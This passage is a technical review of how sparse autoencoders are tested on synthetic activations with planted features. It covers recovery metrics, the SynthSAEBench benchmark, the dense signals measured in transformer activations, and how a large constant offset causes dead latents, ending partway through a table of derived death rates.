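# Dense and low-rank components of transformer activations in planted-feature tests of sparse autoencoders

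## How planted sparse features are used to test sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts a person can interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and says it reached models with billions of parameters in mid-2024. Nobody knows which parts a real model uses, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activity assembled from known parts. These parts are almost always sparse, meaning each is absent from most samples. Real transformers, the family of networks behind current language models, also carry signals present on nearly every token, including a large constant offset and directions that track a token's position in the text. An SAE could do well on the artificial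 data and still handle these dense signals badly.

### Activations and feature directions

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it maintains a vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes an output from this vector and adds the output back to it. An SAE takes as input the vector's value at a chosen layer, called the activation. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B.

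Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation contains a positive multiple of that direction when the concept is present. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives the standard account of superposition, in which a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This works because few concepts are present at once, which keeps the overlap between active directions small. Superposition makes the model harder to interpret because a single neuron responds to many unrelated concepts.

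### What an SAE computes

For an activation $x$ with $D$ entries, an SAE with $L$ hidden units computes

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}.$$

Each hidden unit is called a latent. Its encoder direction is its row of $W_{enc}$, and its decoder direction is its column of $W_{dec}$. Its entry in $f$ is the amount of the decoder direction that goes into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero, and the average number of nonzero entries per token is called the L0.

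The decoder bias $b_{dec}$ matters a good deal for dense signals. The autoencoder adds this fixed vector to every reconstruction and, in the form above, subtracts it from every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses this form, while *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) feeds $x$ to the encoder without the subtraction. Both versions can express the same functions, because $b_{enc}$ can absorb the constant $W_{enc} b_{dec}$, but gradient descent updates their biases differently.

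Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f) + \alpha L_{aux},$$

where $S$ penalises codes that are not sparse and $L_{aux}$ is an optional term that revives latents which have stopped firing. The main SAE designs differ in how they make $f$ sparse.

The original design uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and takes $S$ to be the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' values. This penalty has a usable gradient everywhere, but it also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. If a single latent with value $v$ and a unit-length decoder direction should contribute $c$, the loss is $(c - v)^2 + \lambda v$, which is smallest at $v = c - \lambda/2$. Designers also have to keep the decoder directions at unit length, because otherwise the network can lower the penalty by scaling $f$ down and $W_{dec}$ up.

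A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token. This fixes the L0 in advance at the same value for every token, regardless of how much the token's activation contains. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens. In the SAE that Bussmann and colleagues examined, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replace the batch rule with one global threshold so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over batches.

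JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, leaving values above it unchanged and setting those below it to zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalise the L0 count directly, which avoids the shrinkage of L1. A count has no useful gradient, so they train with straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate one. But Bussmann and colleagues point out that an experimenter cannot set the L0 directly and has to search for the penalty strength that produces the desired value.

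Under all of these rules, whenever a latent is active on a token, it either adds to a penalty or takes up a place that another latent could have had. Only $b_{dec}$ does neither, and it is the same for every token.

### Why features have to be planted

Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the true features of a language model are unknown, so the field relies on proxies. Sparse probing measures how well a handful of latents can classify a known attribute. Another proxy measures how well a language model can predict when a latent fires from a written description of the latent.

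SAEs can score well on proxy metrics without being fully trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real activations while freezing the encoder or decoder at random values, or keeping the decoder close to its random starting point. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether changing latents changes the model's output in the intended way.

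In a planted-feature test, the true feature directions are known because the experimenter picks them. The experimenter generates activations from these directions, trains an SAE on the activations alone, and compares its decoder with the planted directions. The same data can test the proxies. Chanin built a perfect SAE whose decoder consisted of the planted directions, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal, a popular proxy. Sparse probing did better but saturated at its usual setting, where almost all trained SAEs classified single features with over 99% accuracy even though their recovery of the planted directions varied widely.

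### Sparse and dense terms in the generator

Most planted tests use a generator with one kind of term:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i.$$

The $d_i$ are $N$ fixed unit vectors. On each sample, feature $i$ is on with a small probability $p_i$, and its coefficient $c_i$ is positive if it is on and zero otherwise. Published versions vary. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws active coefficients from a shifted exponential distribution. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses 10, 50 or 100 features in 50 dimensions, each on with probability 0.2 and always with a coefficient of one when on. Korznikov and colleagues use a much harder ratio of 3,200 features to 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average.

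*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, states that without further assumptions, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together. This limit applies even in planted tests, so the planted features must switch on and off at least partly independently of one another.

To represent the dense signals of a real transformer, the generator needs two more terms:

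$$x = \mu + Ut + \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i.$$

The vector $\mu$ is the same on every token. $U$ is a matrix with $D$ rows and $r$ orthonormal columns, where $r$ is much smaller than $D$, and $t$ is a list of $r$ mean-zero random numbers, redrawn for each token. The product $Ut$ therefore changes from token to token and is almost never zero, but it always lies in the same $r$-dimensional subspace. A signal that encodes position in the text behaves roughly like this. The final sum is the only sparse term.

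$b_{dec}$ can represent the dense term $\mu$ without making the latents less sparse, provided training brings it to the right value. It cannot represent the other dense term, $Ut$, so any part of $Ut$ that the latents don't represent stays in the reconstruction error.

Published generators sometimes include part of this structure. Simon and colleagues add a constant offset concentrated in a single dimension, which amounts to a $\mu$ with no $Ut$. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a two-dimensional subspace. That resembles $Ut$ geometrically, but only 8 of the 100 features were active on any sample, so the confined features were as sparse as the rest. SAEs recovered the 80 unconfined features almost perfectly, but a latent for a confined feature reappeared in a second training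 run only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many features into a few directions is therefore enough to spoil their individual recovery, even when none of them is dense. An experiment on dense subspaces has to separate the effect of density from the effect of crowding.

### Scoring recovery

Two scores compare the learned decoder directions $w_j$, scaled to unit length, with the planted directions $d_i$. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with planted features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity:

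$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot d_i|.$$

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) gives each planted feature its best match among all latents:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \, (w_j \cdot d_i).$$

MMCS can match one latent that lies between two planted features to both of them, whereas MCC counts it only once. MCC also takes absolute values, so a latent pointing exactly opposite to a planted direction gets a perfect score. This matters little when the planted features are nonnegative, but it becomes relevant when a test includes a signal that can take either sign, as $Ut$ does. Some papers instead report the share of planted features whose best match exceeds a cutoff, but the cutoffs differ, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

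Reconstruction has its own score, explained variance:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}.$$

The denominator of $R^2$ subtracts the mean, so a large constant offset $\mu$ cannot inflate the score, but the dense component $Ut$ can. Suppose the dense subspace is orthogonal to the sparse features, holds 90% of the variance, and is reconstructed perfectly by the SAE. If the SAE then captures only half of the remaining variance, $R^2$ is still 0.95. The effect can be more extreme in real models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the single most variable direction.

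Even without dense terms, reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether an SAE has recovered the planted features. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a variant described below) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; for BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its stricter constraint. With a realistic long tail of rare features, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a larger gap between reconstruction and recovery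 in a test with nested features, where one feature accompanies another. Reconstruction was nearly perfect across 200 training runs, but no run recovered the full dictionary. The median best match was 0.5–0.7 against a criterion of 0.95, and the learned codes were about ten times denser than the true ones.

A planted test with dense terms needs a purely sparse control. Without one, researchers will blame the dense terms for failures that would have happened anyway.

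### SynthSAEBench

The current standard for planted tests comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, who wanted something larger and more realistic than the small one-off generators that each paper had been building for itself. Its standard configuration has these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 |
| Activation dimension | 768 |
| Average features active per sample (L0) | 34 |
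| Firing probabilities | Zipfian with exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 |
| Mean coefficient when active | from 5.0 down to 4.0 |
| Activation norm | mean 28, standard deviation 5 |
| Bias | random direction, norm 0.5 |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees covering 10,880 features |
| Firing correlation | rank 25, scale 0.1 |
| Recommended SAE | 4,096 latents, 200 million training samples |

The activation norm matches that of layer 10 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The feature directions start out random, and an optimiser then pushes them slightly apart. The absolute cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be this crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

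To produce one activation, the generator draws a Gaussian number $g_i$ for every feature and switches on the features whose number exceeds a threshold, set so that feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$. It then draws a size for each active coefficient from a Gaussian with negative values set to zero. Next, it applies the hierarchy, in which a feature lower in a tree can be active only if its parent is, at most one child of each parent stays active, and the child's coefficient scales with the parent's. Finally, the generator adds up the active directions and the bias $b$.

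In the notation above, $b$ is a tiny $\mu$ term, with a norm of 0.5, or 1.8% of the typical activation norm of 28. The sparse features contribute a larger offset. Their coefficients are never negative, so they do not average out, and their sum has a mean of roughly $\sum_i p_i m_i d_i$, where $m_i$ is the mean coefficient of feature $i$ when active. The most frequent feature alone contributes $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ along its own direction, four times the norm of $b$. Because the directions are close to orthogonal, the norm of the total is about the square root of the sum of the squared contributions. With Zipfian frequencies, this is near 5, or a bit under a fifth of the typical norm. Setting $b$ to zero would therefore not centre the data. The offset is still mild compared with those in the real models where Simon and colleagues found means many times larger than the variation around them.

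There is no $Ut$ term. The phrase "rank-25 correlation" could suggest one, but the low-rank structure sits in the Gaussian numbers $g$ that decide which features fire:

$$g = F\epsilon + \sqrt{\delta} \odot \eta.$$

$F$ has 16,384 rows, one per feature, and 25 columns. The vector $\epsilon$ holds 25 shared random numbers, $\eta$ holds an independent random number for each feature, and $\delta$ keeps each $g_i$ at unit variance. When one of the shared numbers is high, a group of features becomes more likely to fire together. This changes the covariance of the activations somewhat, but every activation is still a sum of individually sparse features plus $b$. An SAE that had learned those features would need no more latents to explain the correlation. Varying the rank from 1 to 100 made almost no difference to the results.

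With these firing probabilities, about fifteen of the benchmark's planted features are individually active on more than 10% of samples, a common cutoff for calling a latent dense. An SAE that learned these features correctly would have about fifteen dense latents, each representing one real direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each of several nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activation by itself, had the best MCC despite poor explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance while its feature recovery got worse, so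 it was fitting the accidental overlaps between directions. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally.

They also scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature, using F1, which combines precision and recall. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with the true labels on the 4,096 most frequent features, reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract. In Chanin's later set of 35 SAEs on the same data, MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

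A 4,096-latent SAE cannot give each of 16,384 planted features its own latent, and squared error rewards it for blending several into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this but keep the mismatch on purpose, since SAEs trained on real language models are presumably too narrow as well. That seems reasonable for ranking SAE designs, but it makes the effect of a dense term harder to isolate, because the mismatch lowers MCC even without one. An SAE as wide as the planted dictionary would be a cleaner control.

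They present the benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence, for several reasons they list as limitations. Some concepts may not be single directions. The correlations and hierarchy are simplified, and the geometry includes only random overlap. Nobody knows how many features or how much crowding to imitate. They consider the most important limitation to be that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody thought to model. They do not list signals present on nearly every token. An experimenter could imitate a large constant offset by enlarging the toolkit's existing bias, but a varying dense subspace would require a new term in the generator.

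## Dense signals found in transformer activations

To add realistic dense terms to a planted test, an experimenter needs to know their size and shape in real models. Researchers have measured several candidates directly in activations, mostly while studying other topics such as attention or low-precision training. Some of these signals are not dense, and some that have similar summary statistics need different terms in the generator.

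### Position in the text

Every token has a position, so a signal that encodes position is present at every token. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. BLOOM and Llama 2 supply positional information only inside attention, so their residual streams start with almost none, and the layers add it.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, isolate the signal by averaging. They write the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ as

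$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions in text $c$ minus $\mu$. The last term holds whatever remains. Nothing here depends on a trained dictionary.

Song and Zhong applied this to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2 7B, using texts of 512 tokens. The vectors $\text{pos}_t$ lay close to a subspace of about 9 to 13 dimensions, but they were much larger along some of these dimensions than others. Their stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, was about 2 in most layers of GPT-2 and 1.3 in most layers of BLOOM. A generator with ten equally strong positional directions would therefore spread the positional signal too evenly.

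Song and Zhong measure the size of the positional part by dividing its largest singular value by that of the centred activations. On web text, GPT-2's ratio is 1.00 before the first layer, still 0.97 after layer 8, and 0.08 after the final layer, where position is presumably no longer needed. On code it falls faster, to 0.49 after layer 8. BLOOM's ratio averages about 0.3. A ratio near one means that the strongest positional direction is about as strong as any direction in the data, not that position holds nearly all the variance.

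The positional vectors have low rank because the cosine similarity between $\text{pos}_t$ and $\text{pos}_{t'}$ changes gradually as $t'$ moves away from $t$. Song and Zhong prove that if the table of these similarities is smooth enough, a few slow cosine waves approximate it well, with an error that shrinks like $(8k)^{-m}$ for $k$ waves and smoothness of order $m$. Since $k$ waves span at most $k$ dimensions, the positional vectors must lie near a low-dimensional subspace. In GPT-2, the ten slowest waves capture over 99% of the table's energy. Training on language seems to produce this smoothness. In a small transformer trained on addition, the table was visibly jagged, and the ten slowest waves captured only about half of its energy.

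A circle makes a good toy version of such a curve:

$$\text{pos}_t = \big(\cos(2\pi t/T),\ \sin(2\pi t/T)\big).$$

Both coordinates are nonzero at almost every position, both take negative values, and neighbouring positions have nearly equal coordinates. With $T$ independent on-off features instead, exactly one would be active at each position, and feature 7 would be no closer to feature 8 than to feature 300. The closeness benefits the model because, if a head's attention scores vary smoothly with position and peak at the current token, nearby tokens also get high scores. Song and Zhong offer this as an explanation for why so many heads attend locally.

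*Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) examines how an SAE represents this curve in the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer, where every activation is exactly a token vector plus a position vector. About 50 of the SAE's 24,576 latents encoded position. Before the ReLU, each one's value was roughly a sine wave over positions, but it rose above zero only once, so the latent fired on a single stretch of the text. The SAE had therefore split the curve into local pieces. Chughtai and Lau point out that each piece is easy to describe, but the descriptions lose the geometry of the whole. Past position 128, where the SAE's training texts ended, latents for particular words also began to misfire, including one for arrows that fired on "leep", because a dense signal that the SAE had not learned was leaking into its sparse latents.

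Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's activations after the first layer are almost orthogonal to those before it and about eleven times longer, so the model must write position again rather than simply carry the original position vectors forward. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for neurons that respond similarly in five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. They found a family of neurons, concentrated in the first three layers, that respond to absolute position regardless of the token and could write this position information. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from SAE latents. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found latents that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, so position may involve more than one curve.

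The generator should represent position in the $Ut$ term. Drawing the entries of $t$ as independent Gaussians, as is usual, fills the whole subspace, whereas real positional coordinates stay on a curve. An SAE can cover a curve with a few dozen local latents, as Chughtai and Lau's did, but it can't cover a Gaussian cloud this way. A test meant to imitate position should therefore draw $t$ as a random point on a smooth curve.

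Song and Zhong's $\text{ctx}_c$ is an easier case because the ordinary sparse sum can represent it. It is present on every token of a text and similar across texts on the same topic, but each topic is absent from most tokens in a large corpus. In GPT-2, $\text{ctx}_c$ is also nearly orthogonal to position, with an average cosine of about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.1 for random vectors. In Llama 2 the average is 0.19 to 0.32, so assuming an orthogonal dense subspace is less safe there.

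### The common offset

Researchers first noticed a shared offset in word embeddings. As *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts, Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that word vectors have a large common mean and a few strong directions that reflect word frequency more than meaning. Other researchers then found a similar pattern across the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, where activations point in broadly the same direction even for unrelated tokens. This property, called anisotropy, varies widely between models. Of the six recent language models that *Kronecker Embeddings* compares, GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next most anisotropic model.

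The most detailed recent measurements come from Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on 100 billion tokens and followed the mean $\mu$ as training went on. Late in training, almost every token's activation in the deepest layer had a positive cosine with $\mu$. Along another strong direction, the signs were mixed. They measure the size of the offset as

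$$R = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}},$$

which generally grew during training, most of all in the early and middle layers. This is a rescaled form of the outlier severity $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$ used by Simon and colleagues, where $\sigma$ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations: $R^2 = \gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$.

Cao and colleagues also found that $\mu$ had a cosine of up to 0.99 with the leading singular direction of the activations. They did not subtract the mean first, and a large enough offset always becomes the leading direction of uncentred data. The result therefore confirms that the offset is large, but it is not evidence that activations vary strongly along $\mu$.

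A constant offset can easily be mistaken for a collection of rare extreme values. For example, if a coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, its magnitude exceeds 5 about once in 1.7 million tokens when its mean is zero, but on 2.3% of tokens when its mean is 3. In the deep layers of the trained Qwen3 model, the mean accounted for a median of about 95% of the squared size of the largest 0.1% of entries, up from a negligible share early in training. When Cao and colleagues stored the mean separately during 4-bit training, the final loss was 1.19% higher than with 16-bit training, compared with 2.05% higher for Nvidia's method of smoothing outliers.

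The offset's benefit to the model is less clear. At the late checkpoint, the feed-forward blocks did most of the amplifying, but this alone doesn't show that the offset has a function. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the syntax of language favours a low-dimensional linear organisation, and that anisotropy may therefore be a useful form of compression. That would explain activations confined to a few directions more readily than it would explain a large constant offset.

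The offset can also be concentrated in a few coordinates. Simon and colleagues call a coordinate a dimension-level outlier if its average is large compared with how much it varies between tokens. They found a handful of these coordinates that were far larger than the rest on every input in the protein models ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, but none in GPT-2. Rotating the axes can turn dimension-level outliers into an offset spread across many coordinates, or the reverse, and the generator can represent both with $\mu$.

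### Very large values on a few tokens

The word "outlier" is also used for activations that are not dense. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few activation values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first period or newline. The paper counts an activation as massive only if its magnitude is above 100, but *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) drops this threshold because smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

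*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values through Llama 2 and 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, the following layers leave them almost unchanged, and blocks near the end cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block in layer 2 adds them and the one in layer 31 removes them. In Qwen3 8B, they last from layer 7 to the final two of its 36 layers.

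For the affected tokens, the feed-forward block behaves like a quadratic amplifier. If $\tilde h$ is its normalised input, its output in an affected coordinate $k$ is roughly

$$\lambda_k (s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where the direction $s$ is nearly the same for all affected coordinates and $\lambda_k$ is very large. A token whose input aligns with $s$ therefore sets off all the coordinates together, in nearly fixed proportions, which amounts to one fixed direction in activation space. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find an even simpler trigger: a single coordinate of the block's input, the same one for every text in a given model.

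Models use these values for attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when a head has nothing useful to attend to, it can put the leftover weight on a token that contributes little, called an attention sink. The values carry no information about the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in the original experiments, setting them to zero badly damaged the model, but replacing them with their averages did little harm. Sun, Chen and colleagues called them indispensable, which is true for a model that already relies on them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress them by changing the architecture, without harming language modelling or removing the attention sinks.

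These token-level outliers differ from dimension-level ones in the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation. If a coordinate equals $A$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is $pA$ and its standard deviation is $A\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The ratio is therefore $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which for one token in 512 is 0.04, however large $A$ is. For a dimension-level outlier, the ratio is well above one. Token-level outliers inflate the variance far more than the mean, so a single direction can dominate the explained variance, as it did in Delisle and Tan's SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B. An SAE can capture these outliers with one latent that fires on a few tokens, but not with its decoder bias.

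Massive activations may also have distorted some measurements of position. Song and Zhong's positional ratio for Llama 2 averages between 0.07 and 0.21, depending on the text. It hardly changes across most layers, and the stable rank is close to 1.0. Massive activations also produce a fixed direction with a constant value through the middle layers. Song and Zhong removed the first token of each text but not the first period or newline, which usually comes early and would show up in the positional averages. If massive activations are the cause, the Llama 2 figures are a poor measure of the strength of position on ordinary tokens.

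### Directions the output barely reads

After the last layer, a language model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A singular value decomposition of $W_U$ ranks the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that in GPT-2 Small the singular values drop almost to zero around the 755th of 768, so the last dozen or so directions have almost no direct effect on the logits.

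They can still have an indirect effect through the final normalisation. Split the centred activation into a part $x_{\text{read}}$ that affects the logits and a part $x_{\text{null}}$ in the weakly read directions. Leaving out constants, the logits are

$$\frac{W_U\, x_{\text{read}}}{\sqrt{\|x_{\text{read}}\|^2 + \|x_{\text{null}}\|^2}}.$$

Increasing the length of $x_{\text{null}}$ shrinks all the logits by the same factor. If it grows from zero to the length of $x_{\text{read}}$, the logits shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The ranking of tokens stays the same, but the model spreads its probability more evenly across them.

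Some neurons in the last layers raise or lower the model's confidence. According to Stolfo and colleagues, Katz and Belinkov first noticed these neurons in GPT-2 and speculated that they act as regularisers by adding a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues later found them independently and named them entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, they found one that lowers confidence and another that raises it, with nearly opposite output directions (cosine −0.89), so the signal can move either way along a line. Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing each neuron at its average value, once normally and once with the normalisation factor frozen. Freezing the factor removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma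 2B and Llama 2 7B.

Stolfo and colleagues found a second way that Pythia 410M adjusts its confidence. Some neurons move the output towards or away from overall token frequencies by acting along a single direction that $W_U$ does map to the logits.

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that the weakest 5% of directions in Llama 2 instead serve mainly to create attention sinks. In the 13B model, an early feed-forward block writes a huge vector into these directions on the first token, which makes that token an attention sink. Removing the component in these directions from the first token alone hurt predictions badly. Swapping this component between other tokens at the same position in different texts did not cause the same sharp damage. Much of the size in these directions therefore comes from massive activations on a few tokens.

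On ordinary tokens, the weakly read part averaged less than 0.75 times the length of the rest. A ratio of 0.75 would put 36% of the squared length in 5% of the directions. These directions may well carry more than their share, but 0.75 is only an upper limit. A generator should not copy the first token's enormous values into a term that is present in every sample.

The confidence signal also appears in a limited range of layers. Gurnee and colleagues found their two neurons in the last two layers of GPT-2 Medium, and Stolfo and colleagues mainly studied final layers. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found latents linked to output entropy near the end of Gemma 2 2B. These findings are good evidence for including the signal when imitating late layers, but much weaker evidence for doing so with middle layers.

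### The signals as generator terms

| Signal | Constant or varying | Rank | Generator term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Varying | About 9–13, with most of the strength in one or two directions | $Ut$, with $t$ on a smooth curve |
| Topic of the text | Constant within a text, varying between texts | Depends on the number of topics | Sparse sum |
| Common mean | Constant | 1 | $\mu$ |
| Dimension-level outliers | Nearly constant | 1 | $\mu$, concentrated in a few coordinates |
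| Massive activations | Nearly constant on a few tokens, absent from the rest | About 1 | Sparse sum, with a very small $p_i$ and a very large $c_i$ |
| Confidence signal in weakly read directions | Varying | At most about 12 in GPT-2 Small | $Ut$, for late layers |
| Token-frequency signal | Varying | 1 | $Ut$, for late layers |

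## How a large constant offset stops latents from learning

The constant $\mu$ has been tested more directly than the other dense terms in the generator. Simon and colleagues planted offsets of many sizes while looking for the cause of dead latents, which never fire on any evaluation token and so waste part of the dictionary. They had first trained TopK SAEs with the same width, sparsity and range of learning rates on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold 3. In ESM3, the share fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since the SAEs had the same settings, the cause had to lie in the activations, and the layers with many dead latents were those with dimension-level outliers.

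Most of the latents were dead before the first training step, although the researchers had first guessed that these coordinates distorted the gradients and gradually disrupted training.

### What the offset does to a new latent

A latent's pre-activation is the number that enters the nonlinearity. At the start of training the biases are usually zero and the latent's encoder direction $w$ is random, so the pre-activation is just $w \cdot x$. If $\mu$ is the average activation, this splits into two parts:

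$$w \cdot x = \underbrace{w \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every token. Only the signal depends on what the token is.

Suppose one coordinate is close to 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate has its pre-activation shifted by +10. The signal from the other coordinates has a standard deviation of only about 1, so the pre-activation is positive on every token. With a weight of −0.01, the shift is −10 and the pre-activation is always negative. Typical weights are larger than this. A random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions has entries of magnitude about 0.03, which would give a shift of around 30 in either direction.

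A latent that points away from the constant offset $\mu$ is dead because it outputs zero on every token. A small change to its weights leaves its output at zero, so the reconstruction error does not change. The gradient on those weights is therefore zero, and the latent cannot recover by itself. A latent that points towards $\mu$ is dense because it is positive on every token, but at this stage its firing carries no information about the text.

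A TopK SAE can also lose latents whose pre-activations are positive. When the offset is large, the $k$ latents that fire on each token are nearly always those with the largest shifts. A latent with a moderate positive shift never ranks high enough to fire.

### Deriving the death rates

How many latents die depends on the size of the shifts relative to the signals, which the outlier severity $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$ measures. The dot product of a random unit vector in $D$ dimensions with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation $\|v\|/\sqrt{D}$. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{D}$ across latents. The average squared length of $x - \mu$ is $\|\sigma\|^2$, so the signals have a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{D}$.

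Now take a latent whose shift is $-s$ and evaluate it on $N$ tokens. It stays dead if no token has a signal larger than $s$. Simon and colleagues place the boundary where the expected number of such tokens is one, which happens when $s$ equals $C$ standard deviations of the signal, with

$$C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For 100,000 tokens $C$ is 4.26, and it only ranges from 3.72 to 4.75 as $N$ goes from ten thousand to a million, so the exact cutoff matters little. The share of latents with a shift below the boundary is

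$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The dimension $D$ cancels because it scales shifts and signals equally. The offset matters only through its norm, so concentrating it in one coordinate or spreading it over many makes no difference.

For a TopK SAE with $n$ latents, the bar is higher than zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the signals are too small to reorder the latents much, so the value needed to reach the top $k$ is nearly the same on every token. It is the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed, or $t_k$ standard deviations of the shift distribution, with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. Replacing zero with this bar gives

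$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8192$, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formulas give these rates at the start of training:

| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Positive on some tokens only | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 61% | 94% |
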